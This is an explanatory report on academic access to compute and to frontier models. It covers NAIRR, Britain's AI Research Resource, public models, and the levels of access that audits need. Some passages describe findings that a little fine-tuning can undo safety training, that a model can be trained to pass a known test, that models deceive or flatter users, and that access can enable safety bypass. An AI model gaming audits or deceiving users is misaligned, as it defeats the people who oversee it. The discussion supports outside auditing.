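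The hardware figures are unreliable. Only 16.5% of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. The data also don't fully support the team's conclusion that more GPU power makes a leading conference more likely to accept a paper. The evidence on rejected papers comes from one conference, where accepted and rejected papers had used very similar hardware.

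In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 38.5% that gave enough detail, they estimated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest set-up mentioned by the maximum speed of each. They then ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers on the same topic from the same year, and adjusted for the conference, team size and number of organisations involved.

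From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the computing capability each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. In the adjusted analysis of 2,194 papers, having ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Hardware explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation between papers.

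The small effect of compute in these results depends on the measure. When Chen and colleagues counted citations instead of ranking papers, ten times the hardware was associated with 61% more expected citations. With another ranking method, the effect shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Citation counts give a lot of weight to a few very highly cited papers, so compute may do more to produce an occasional hit than to help the typical paper.

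Neither study can show what extra compute would achieve. Groups with good hardware also tend to have well-known members and industry partners, who attract citations anyway, so the correlation may overstate the hardware's effect. Chen and colleagues tested this by controlling for authors' earlier citations and their institutions' visibility. The estimate fell only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 points in a sample of 2,077 papers, but they could not measure talent or the quality of an idea.

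Other problems bias the results in the opposite direction, toward understating the value of computing power. Both studies look almost entirely at completed research. A group with four GPUs chooses questions that four GPUs can answer, and the experiments it couldn't afford produce no papers to count. Chen and colleagues also compared papers within topics, so they left out any advantage a group gets from being able to enter an expensive and popular topic, such as AI agents. And a team that does all its work through a company's API may depend on enormous computers while reporting no GPUs.

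Citations are also a poor measure of some of what the public would be paying for. A careful study confirming a company's safety claim might attract few citations and still be worth the money.

A government could get better evidence from its own programme. If it had more good applications than its machines could support, it could hold a lottery among those that reviewers rated about equally, then compare what the winners and losers had achieved a few years later.

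### Do falling prices close the gap?

AI is getting cheaper quickly, which might seem to solve the problem without public funding. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 per question. That lowers the cost of asking ten thousand questions from $3,000 to $4.

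Estimates of how fast the price of using a model is falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on a second. These falls matter most to researchers who use AI as a tool or who study a model by putting questions to it.

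People who want to study a model's internals have also benefited. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A researcher with one good GPU could therefore study the internals of a model that performed about as well as the previous year's best.

In Chen and colleagues' data, the median paper's hardware became almost 14 times as fast between 2020 and 2025, reaching the speed of about four A100s. Over the same five years, training compute for frontier language models, growing fivefold a year, would have increased about 3,000-fold. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures hardware speed and the second counts all the calculations in a training run, but longer training runs are unlikely to explain most of a difference that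 large.

Falling prices therefore mostly help universities study what last year's best models could do, while the newest abilities remain too expensive to study. A year's delay hardly matters for research on how neural networks store facts, but it matters a lot for finding out whether a model already on sale can help criminals break into a hospital's computers.

Li's proposal of a yearly budget for ten years made more sense than a one-off purchase because the largest training runs keep growing, while a supercomputer doesn't get faster after it is built. Suppose a new supercomputer could manage a training run a tenth the size of the largest in the world. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, after three years it could manage less than a thousandth. A single large grant would therefore buy only a few years near the frontier.

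## What have governments paid for so far?

The US government planned a recurring research budget like the one Li had proposed, but has paid for something much smaller. Congress ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) more than five years ago but still hasn't passed a law authorizing it, and the NAIRR relies on computers that belong to others. Britain has bought supercomputers for AI research, and a few governments have helped to pay for models.

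### A $2.6 billion plan

Congress ordered the plan in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, much as the Stanford letter had asked. In June 2021 the government appointed the NAIRR Task Force, made up of 12 experts split equally between universities, government and private organisations. The task force held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 specialists and asked the public for comments twice. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

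Most of the money, $2.25 billion, would pay for resources such as computers, data, software and training. The government would spend it in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so some of the equipment would always be fairly new. Each round's resources would last six years. An independent organisation would run the system for $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost another $5 million a year.

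The task force wanted both "capacity", the ability to serve many users, and "capability", the ability to run the most demanding jobs. For capability, it asked for at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3.

The plan averages $433 million a year, about what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in four days. Full funding would still have changed what a department with four GPUs could attempt.

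### A pilot on borrowed machines

The task force had also described a pilot that could start while Congress arranged the full resource, and researchers got only the pilot. President Biden ordered it in 2023, and the NSF opened it in January 2024. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but an NSF spokesman said the pilot was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Trump's AI Action Plan then backed the pilot. It was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but it continued after that.

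The NSF runs the pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which contribute computing time, data, models and software, according to its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the resource. By then the pilot had served over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states in 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total a year later at about 900 in all 50 states, so the pilot was growing faster in its third year than in its first. The NSF itself counts over 800 research projects, which probably leaves out some of the teaching.

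All these figures count people who received something. To judge what the pilot achieved, you would also need to know what they found and what they could have done without its support.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a slide deck for applicants, listed the machines on offer in January 2026. The federally supported ones had about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs in total, mostly at university computing centres. Only 1,360 were from the H100 generation or its close relative, Grace Hopper. The others were older, including 472 V100s, a chip from 2017. Pilot users also have to share at least some of these machines with researchers from other federal programmes. The total is about a third of the number of GPUs that Swiss universities were about to share in 2024.

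The largest group of modern chips was Vista, in Texas, with 608. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take 170 days on four A100s. As a rough guide, if the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 608 chips could work together at A100 speed without losing any time, Vista could train a model the size of GPT-3 in about four weeks and one with a trillion parameters in just over five months. Vista's chips are faster than A100s, but large jobs lose time to coordination, and companies now train on far more text than was used for Pythia. An academic team with sole use of Vista for a month could in principle repeat OpenAI's 2020 training of GPT-3.

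Companies also contribute, though it is hard to tell how much. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100s, equivalent to running about 114 of them for a year. Microsoft and IBM offered cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered the use of their models. Dahan and colleagues marked the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". A laboratory that needs the same machine for three years can't safely rely on donations like these.

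### How a researcher gets computing time

The pilot provides machine time and credits but doesn't fund salaries. According to Dahan and colleagues, applicants write up to three pages on the research goal, the computing and support needed, and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches successful proposals to particular machines or services, sometimes changing the amount or offering a different resource. Applicants receive a decision within three months. Successful applicants get access one to three weeks later and must use their allocation within 12 months.

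The project must relate to AI, and the team must work in the United States and make its results openly available. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a participating federal laboratory, lists universities, non-profits, public agencies and small businesses with federal grants among the eligible applicants. Most resources don't require US citizenship.

Applicants have to show how they calculated the computing time they need. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who each use ordinary computing notebooks for six hours a week over 18 weeks, which comes to 16,200 hours. For a final project, each student also needs a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks. That adds 3,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running four GPUs continuously for a month.

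A three-page application is far less work than an ordinary grant application, which should help smaller colleges that lack grant-writing staff. But reviewers also want evidence that the team can work at the scale it asks for, and a team that has only had four GPUs can't easily provide it. The pilot added a start-up route for such teams. A team fills in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and hears within two weeks whether it can try out one machine for up to three months. It can then use measurements from the trial to support a larger request.

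The matching committee includes someone from every organisation that supplies resources, including companies. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. This is a sensible protection for researchers who plan to test one of those companies' products, but it doesn't cover those who want to use a company's donated credits to do it.

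Researchers may need protection from the government too. In Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*, Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says that public computing programmes help, provided they have safeguards for independence from the governments that fund them. The NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, after investigators from the Department of Government Efficiency decided that the projects focused too much on diversity. Government Executive reports that some of those grants had paid for work on detecting deepfakes.

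The wording of NAIRR's aims has also changed. One of the four goals the NAIRR Task Force set in 2023 was to increase the diversity of talent. The NSF's 2025 list is similar but replaces that goal with expanding the AI workforce. It keeps the aim most useful for scrutinising companies, which now covers AI "interpretability, security, and trust". Dahan and colleagues also include testing existing models for capabilities and security among the sample projects they suggest to applicants.

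### What the $35 million buys

On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years.

In its call for bids, the NSF said it expected to make a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years, and Bruch, writing for the winning centre, gives the same total. Tech Brew mistakenly reported in 2025 that the NSF would spend $35 million a year for up to five years, or up to $175 million in total.

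This money pays for coordinating the organisations that supply the computers, building a single website where researchers can find and request them, training and supporting users, and gradually taking over jobs that separate teams do for the pilot. The NSF explicitly ruled out using it to buy computers for research, or to pay the centre to do its own research or run competitions for new resources. All the compute still comes from the partners, which are either federally funded centres or private companies.

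The task force had budgeted about $60 million a year for similar work, so the centre is getting less than an eighth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the task force was planning a much larger system and other teams still perform some of the pilot's functions. The NSF asked for a "lean" operation, but that limits how much help a small college can expect, and the help may matter almost as much as the hardware.

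The centre must set up a User Forum and let it elect a chair and a board from NAIRR's users. This is probably "involve" on the IAP2 spectrum, since the forum can report problems and press for changes but the NSF keeps control of priorities and money. The NSF will review the centre after two years and may renew the award for another five.

In August 2026 the NSF also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which could add computers. The hubs will bring together local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists to widen access to compute, and the operations centre will coordinate with them. In the opinion piece *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) suggests that the centre could also let universities lend each other idle machines. Lenders would need something in return, such as computing time or a share of the research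 funding, because they pay for the electricity and staff. The idea is worth trying, but universities whose researchers already wait days to use a machine won't have much idle time to lend.

### Why Congress has not put NAIRR into law

NAIRR has survived a change of president, but a later president could still drop it, or the NSF could let the money run out. A law establishing NAIRR permanently would make both less likely. Members of both parties introduced a bill to do this, the first CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it went no further before that Congress ended.

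Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. Two senators from each party followed with their own version on 29 April 2026. It would offer researchers datasets, training, places to test AI systems and what FedScoop calls "structured access to AI models". Structured access lets vetted outsiders study a model through controlled interfaces without being given the model itself. This could matter a great deal to universities, depending on what the companies agreed to open.

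On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House bill again, this time by 29 votes to 0, according to the record kept by House Science Committee Republicans. Obernolte said the worry behind the bill is that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the House bill, showed no further action by early September, and the full House does not seem to have voted on it since. The Senate bill had not moved beyond its introduction by June, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026). Both bills will expire unless this Congress passes them by the end of December.

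The bill has probably stalled because it has never been urgent. The pilot works without a law, so another year's delay has no visible effect, and the midterm elections also competed for Congress's time in 2026. Open opposition isn't the obstacle. The bill has 35 sponsors in the House, 26 of them Democrats, and its supporters include industry groups and some universities.

According to MeriTalk, the House sponsors' bill would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new federal appropriations. The committee's replacement text made only "conforming and technical changes", so this presumably still holds. Leaving out new money makes the bill easier to vote for but much less valuable, because NAIRR would gain a permanent place in law but still depend on whatever agencies and companies chose to give, roughly as it does now. Even a law that named a sum would only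 authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

Obernolte has also included NAIRR in broader bills. In early June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish NAIRR, let it accept cash, services and property from private donors, and include it in a programme for testing the security of AI systems. The bill would also override state AI laws for three years.

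The draft's restriction on state laws drew opposition. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, a technology trade association welcomes the NAIRR provisions, while the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the restriction "a generational mistake". House Democrats' own commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive discussion. A package can help pass a popular measure that would never get its own floor vote, but a measure nobody objected to can also fail because of opposition to the rest of the package. In July the two sponsors took the rules on auditing AI developers out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

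Adding the legislation to the yearly defence bill might work better, because Congress nearly always passes that bill. The 2020 act that created the task force became law as part of a defence bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said in a statement published by her office in June that she hoped the House would take up the committee's AI bills before this Congress ends, but she did not say how.

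### Britain bought the computers

The British government started with hardware, spending £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which consists of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. In January 2025 it committed £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). The table compares these amounts with the American ones.

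| Programme | Budget | Average per year | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR as planned in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | $433 million | Computers, data, software, training and running costs |
| The part of that plan for running NAIRR | $55 million to $65 million a year | About $60 million | Coordination and management |
| NAIRR Operations Center, 2026 | $35 million over five years | $7 million | Coordination, a website and user support |
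| Expansion of the UK's AI Research Resource | £1 billion from 2025 to 2030 | About £200 million | More computing capacity |

The $7 million doesn't include what the American government spends on the supercomputers that NAIRR users share. But the US hasn't promised a dedicated budget, as Britain has with a fifth as many people.

UKRI, the public body that funds British research, offers computing time in different amounts. Its gateway route gives up to 10,000 GPU hours, to use within three months. That equals fewer than five GPUs running continuously, or about what the typical academic already had. It is most useful to researchers who have no GPUs or who want to test a method before asking for more time. The larger innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours, to use within six months. The maximum equals about 34 GPUs running continuously.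 Even at A100 speed, 150,000 hours would be enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model nine times, with one ingredient changed in each run. A team with four GPUs of its own would need more than four years to do the same.

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the early stages of the AI Research Resource for the government. Its report, summarised in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), describes the speed of the set-up as "remarkable" for a government project. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users, who included companies and public bodies, said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated that Britain's spending on AI compute in general would return £6 for every £1 spent.

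These results are encouraging, but the evidence is not strong. Users who were given free use of a supercomputer have a reason to speak well of it, and "innovations" is a vague term. A survey of users also can't show what they would have done without the machines. The sixfold return is a central estimate that also covers other investments, so it doesn't show what return Dawn and Isambard-AI have produced.

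The machines are also ageing, as the NAIRR task force feared its own machines would. In November 2025, Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd on a standard list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A year later, they ranked 15th and 117th.

Capacity met demand during the period London Economics studied, but the evaluators already saw signs of strain. The government has begun sharing the resource with start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, its venture fund, so universities, which have been the heaviest users, could face more competition for time on the machines.

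A second consultancy, Technopolis, predicted that demand for AI compute would grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from between 33 billion and 40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The government has promised a twentyfold expansion by 2030. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of current British demand for advanced compute. I wouldn't base a budget on either estimate, because the two are hard to reconcile. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours would require more than half a million H100s running all year, and no British research computer comes close to that. The 15% probably describes the survey's respondents, many of whom already used the national facilities.

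Technopolis found that research referring to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. Most of these scholars presumably use AI as a tool for their own subjects. If so, public machines will increasingly serve people who want to use AI, and researchers who want to study AI itself will have to compete with them.

### Other shared computers, and public models

The Genesis Mission, a US federal programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI, has the same emphasis on use. Bruch quotes no budget for NAIRR's part in it, but Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new operations centre, considers NAIRR and the mission aligned because the centre gives the wider research community access to computing and data. This could help a materials scientist a lot, but someone studying why a commercial model deceives its users would need different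 things, starting with access to the model.

American states have their own projects. New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities with more than $400 million in public and private money for a shared computing centre. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, provides for a group of experts to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The EU's "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. The EU also began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 to pool compute, data and expertise for AI in science.

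All of these are shared computers, which many teams use for separate projects. With a publicly funded model, by contrast, one team carries out a large training run and everyone else can study the result. A researcher at a small college can download the model and start work the same day, without applying for the months of computing used to train it.

The NSF has also funded this approach. In August 2025, it and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to develop open models for science. The NSF's share was $75 million, more than twice what it later awarded the NAIRR Operations Center. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, committed slightly more than half of the total, so even this public project depends on it.

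In Switzerland, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train the Apertus models, released in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so a university can trace what Apertus learned from. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a regional project to build a model that reflects Latin America's languages and culture better than models built elsewhere do.

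None of these projects has produced a frontier model. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think, one of the strongest models released with its data and training code, roughly matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so as of December 2026 OLMo 3.1 Think is well over a year behind the frontier, and probably further behind on tasks those benchmarks don't cover.

The delay won't matter to a linguist studying how the mix of languages in the training data affects a model's answers, because they can learn more from Apertus than from any closed model, however capable. But anyone who wants to check a company's safety claims about its newest model still needs access to that model.

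## What access does research on a model need?

The access a researcher needs depends on the question. A researcher can count a model's mistakes from its outputs alone, but explaining those mistakes usually requires looking inside the model, and perhaps at the text the company trained it on.

### What a researcher can see

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The prompt passes through many layers of calculation, and researchers call the intermediate results activations. The model then gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and software converts these scores into probabilities. If "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1 and every other token has a probability of zero, the probability of "yes" is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

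With black-box access, a researcher sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities or selected activations. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) treats information about how the company built and tested the model as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The distinction is useful because a researcher can have a model's weights and know nothing about its training data.

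| What the researcher gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | How often does the model give dangerous medical advice? | Why does it give that advice? |
| Token probabilities | How close was the model to giving a different answer? | Which information in the prompt tipped the balance? |
| Activations | Does the model distinguish true statements from false ones internally? | What in its training taught it to? |
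| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring back an ability the company tried to remove? | Where in the model was that ability stored? |
| Weights | Will another team get the same result in five years? | Had the model already seen the test questions in training? |
| Training data | Did the data include the test questions? | Did the model learn anything from them? |
| Documentation | Did the company know about a fault before release? | Is the documentation accurate? |

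### A worked example

Suppose employers use a closed model to decide which job applicants to interview, and a researcher wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike.

With black-box access, the researcher submits 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, changing nothing else. The model gives both versions the same answer in 900 cases. In 70 cases it recommends interviewing only the man, and in 30 only the woman. Men therefore have an advantage of four percentage points, with a margin of error of about two.

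Token probabilities make the test more sensitive. For one particular CV, the probability of an interview might be 73% with the man's name and 69% with the woman's. To measure that difference from text alone, the researcher would have to submit each version about 1,000 times just to get the margin of error down to four points. With probabilities, one request for each version is enough. (If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs, so the researcher would still have to repeat the test.)

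Swapping the names on applications can miss a lot, because the model might also infer an applicant's sex from a mention of a women's football team or a career break. A researcher who can read the model's activations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the applicant's sex from them. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about whether a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than similar answers to both groups would be.

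A successful probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to remove it and see if the gap shrinks. This requires permission to change the model's internals as well as read them.

Fine-tuning can help test a company's claim that it has already fixed the problem. The researcher could train a copy of the model on a few hundred hiring decisions that favour neither sex and see whether the gap returns. If it does, the company's fix probably hid the bias without removing it. This is plausible because Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

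With the weights, the researcher could do all of this without asking the company, and other teams could repeat it. The training data might reveal the source of the bias, such as a collection of old hiring decisions. The company's documents might show that its staff had measured the gap and released the model anyway. But even complete access to the model wouldn't show how many women had lost interviews, because that depends on how employers use the model.

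### What researchers asked for

Structured access is meant to give each project the least access it needs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to identify that minimum. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and seeing background information such as the training data. They then examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

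Of the 37 papers written mainly by company researchers, 26 used only models their authors could access internally. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten relied on open models and five on an API. None of the 19 papers on making models follow people's wishes relied on an API alone, nor did any of the 25 on how models work inside. Bucknall and Trager started their search with the publications of five AI organisations, so company research makes up a larger share of the sample than of the field as a whole. This doesn't explain why company and academic researchers used such different models.

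Seven academic interviewees said that access often decided which projects they took on. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying how the open models did it.

Missing information also led to errors in published work. A researcher who writes as janus published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour, assuming that OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback. The explanation failed because OpenAI had not trained it that way.

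Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research API with five features that ordinary APIs lacked or offered only in part:

- facts about each model's size, training and data
- token scores, and control over how the software picks tokens
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how it works
- families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size

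They left out access to internals because it was sensitive and the white-box methods that relied on it were immature. The second reason has since weakened. By 2026, researchers had used these methods on open-weight models to uncover harmful behaviour that questioning the models had not revealed.

Bucknall and Trager suggest giving sensitive information only to trusted researchers who promise not to share it. They admit that this could limit what those researchers publish, which is a serious problem for universities, where publishing is the main purpose of research. They also suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access. That would stop the company's researchers from turning down projects that compete with theirs, though the company might still choose the board's members.

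### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that questioning a model can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, however many good answers the model gives. Auditors have to guess which questions will expose a fault, and a company that knows the test can train the model to pass it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

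White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can use gradients to work out which small changes to the input push the model towards one. With black-box access, the auditor has to try one input after another. Some of the authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. It is easy to repeat, works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and tests the system's actual behaviour. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since they are faithful only if the auditor tests the same version, with the same filters, on the kind of requests that real users make. Black-box testing may still be enough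 for a regulator who needs to know whether a hiring tool rejects more women, but not why.

The two positions are compatible if black-box access is the least an auditor should accept and some questions require more. A company that offers only black-box access should then have to say so when it quotes an audit. But in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

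Casper and colleagues describe two ways of giving auditors white-box access without handing over the model. In the first, auditors write code, the company runs it on its own machines, and the auditors get the results. The company can give them a mock model and mock data to practise on. In the second, auditors work at the company's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.

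Remote access isn't completely safe, because the results can reveal a lot. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with extensive access to activations could approximate the weights. A company therefore needs to be able to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues want someone else to judge whether the refusal is justified.

### Three levels for testing dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

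| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling, filter responses | Detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
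| AL3, white-box | All activations and gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 | Models whose release depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives much more access than a university researcher gets from an ordinary API, which doesn't include versions of the model without safety training. Some evaluators have also had less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, which calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. A week is enough to find obvious faults, but usually not to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

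Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing safeguards could probably handle any that remain. Companies have at some point offered several parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried using white-box access to a closed model, so the case for AL3 is based on experience with open-weight models.

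The levels are a private proposal, and the EU may interpret "appropriate" differently. They also cover only evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so a sociologist studying bias in hiring would not qualify for any of them.

The labels haven't yet produced a common language either. Four months later, Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels in their report for RUSI, but moved a model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. A company could therefore promise "AL1 access" under either definition. When RUSI held an event on the subject that May, there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or safeguards, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

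### The security case against wide access

Hurel and colleagues set out the security risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. They consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, though they state that their paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. Google has an interest in the question because it would have to open its own models and pay for many of the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues still argue for secure access and reject a blanket restriction.

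It names seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model so that it behaves differently.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards.
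- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account keeps working after the evaluation ends.

Any of these could lead to what the paper calls weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. The paper's summary refers to six types of access, the text describes seven, and the final matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. This table shows only the risks they rate as high.

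| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
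| Connected tools and software | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

The ratings are the experts' judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings show how much damage each type of access could help to cause, but not how often such damage occurs. They also don't count the harm that might follow if nobody outside the company tests the model.

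Most of the paper's real examples don't involve evaluators. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, but DeepSeek would have got those through the API that OpenAI sells to customers, so turning away academics wouldn't have prevented it. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in early 2023. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against sending researchers the weights of a model the company wants to keep closed, but not against letting them run experiments on the company's machines.

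The high ratings for changing a model's internals also depend on how access is set up. If a researcher fine-tunes an isolated copy and the company deletes it afterwards, the changes never reach customers.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. The technical ones are the developer's responsibility and include protected hardware that lets code run on the weights without anyone copying them, interfaces limited to one task, and logins that expire. Most of the procedures would be a shared responsibility, such as screening staff, recording sessions, and agreeing how to report dangerous discoveries. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches, and could protect good-faith researchers from liability.

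These are mostly ordinary security measures, and they are reasonable for access to weights. But some, particularly the proposed security assessment before access begins, could be too much for a small university group that wants only token probabilities. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take its know-how to competitors, who regularly try to hire them. If a company trusts hundreds of employees with its secrets, it could probably find a way to share them with a few carefully chosen professors.

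### Would small public versions do?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to avoid most of the security problem. They want governments to require every company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data, then train it further to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model, and anyone could download its weights.

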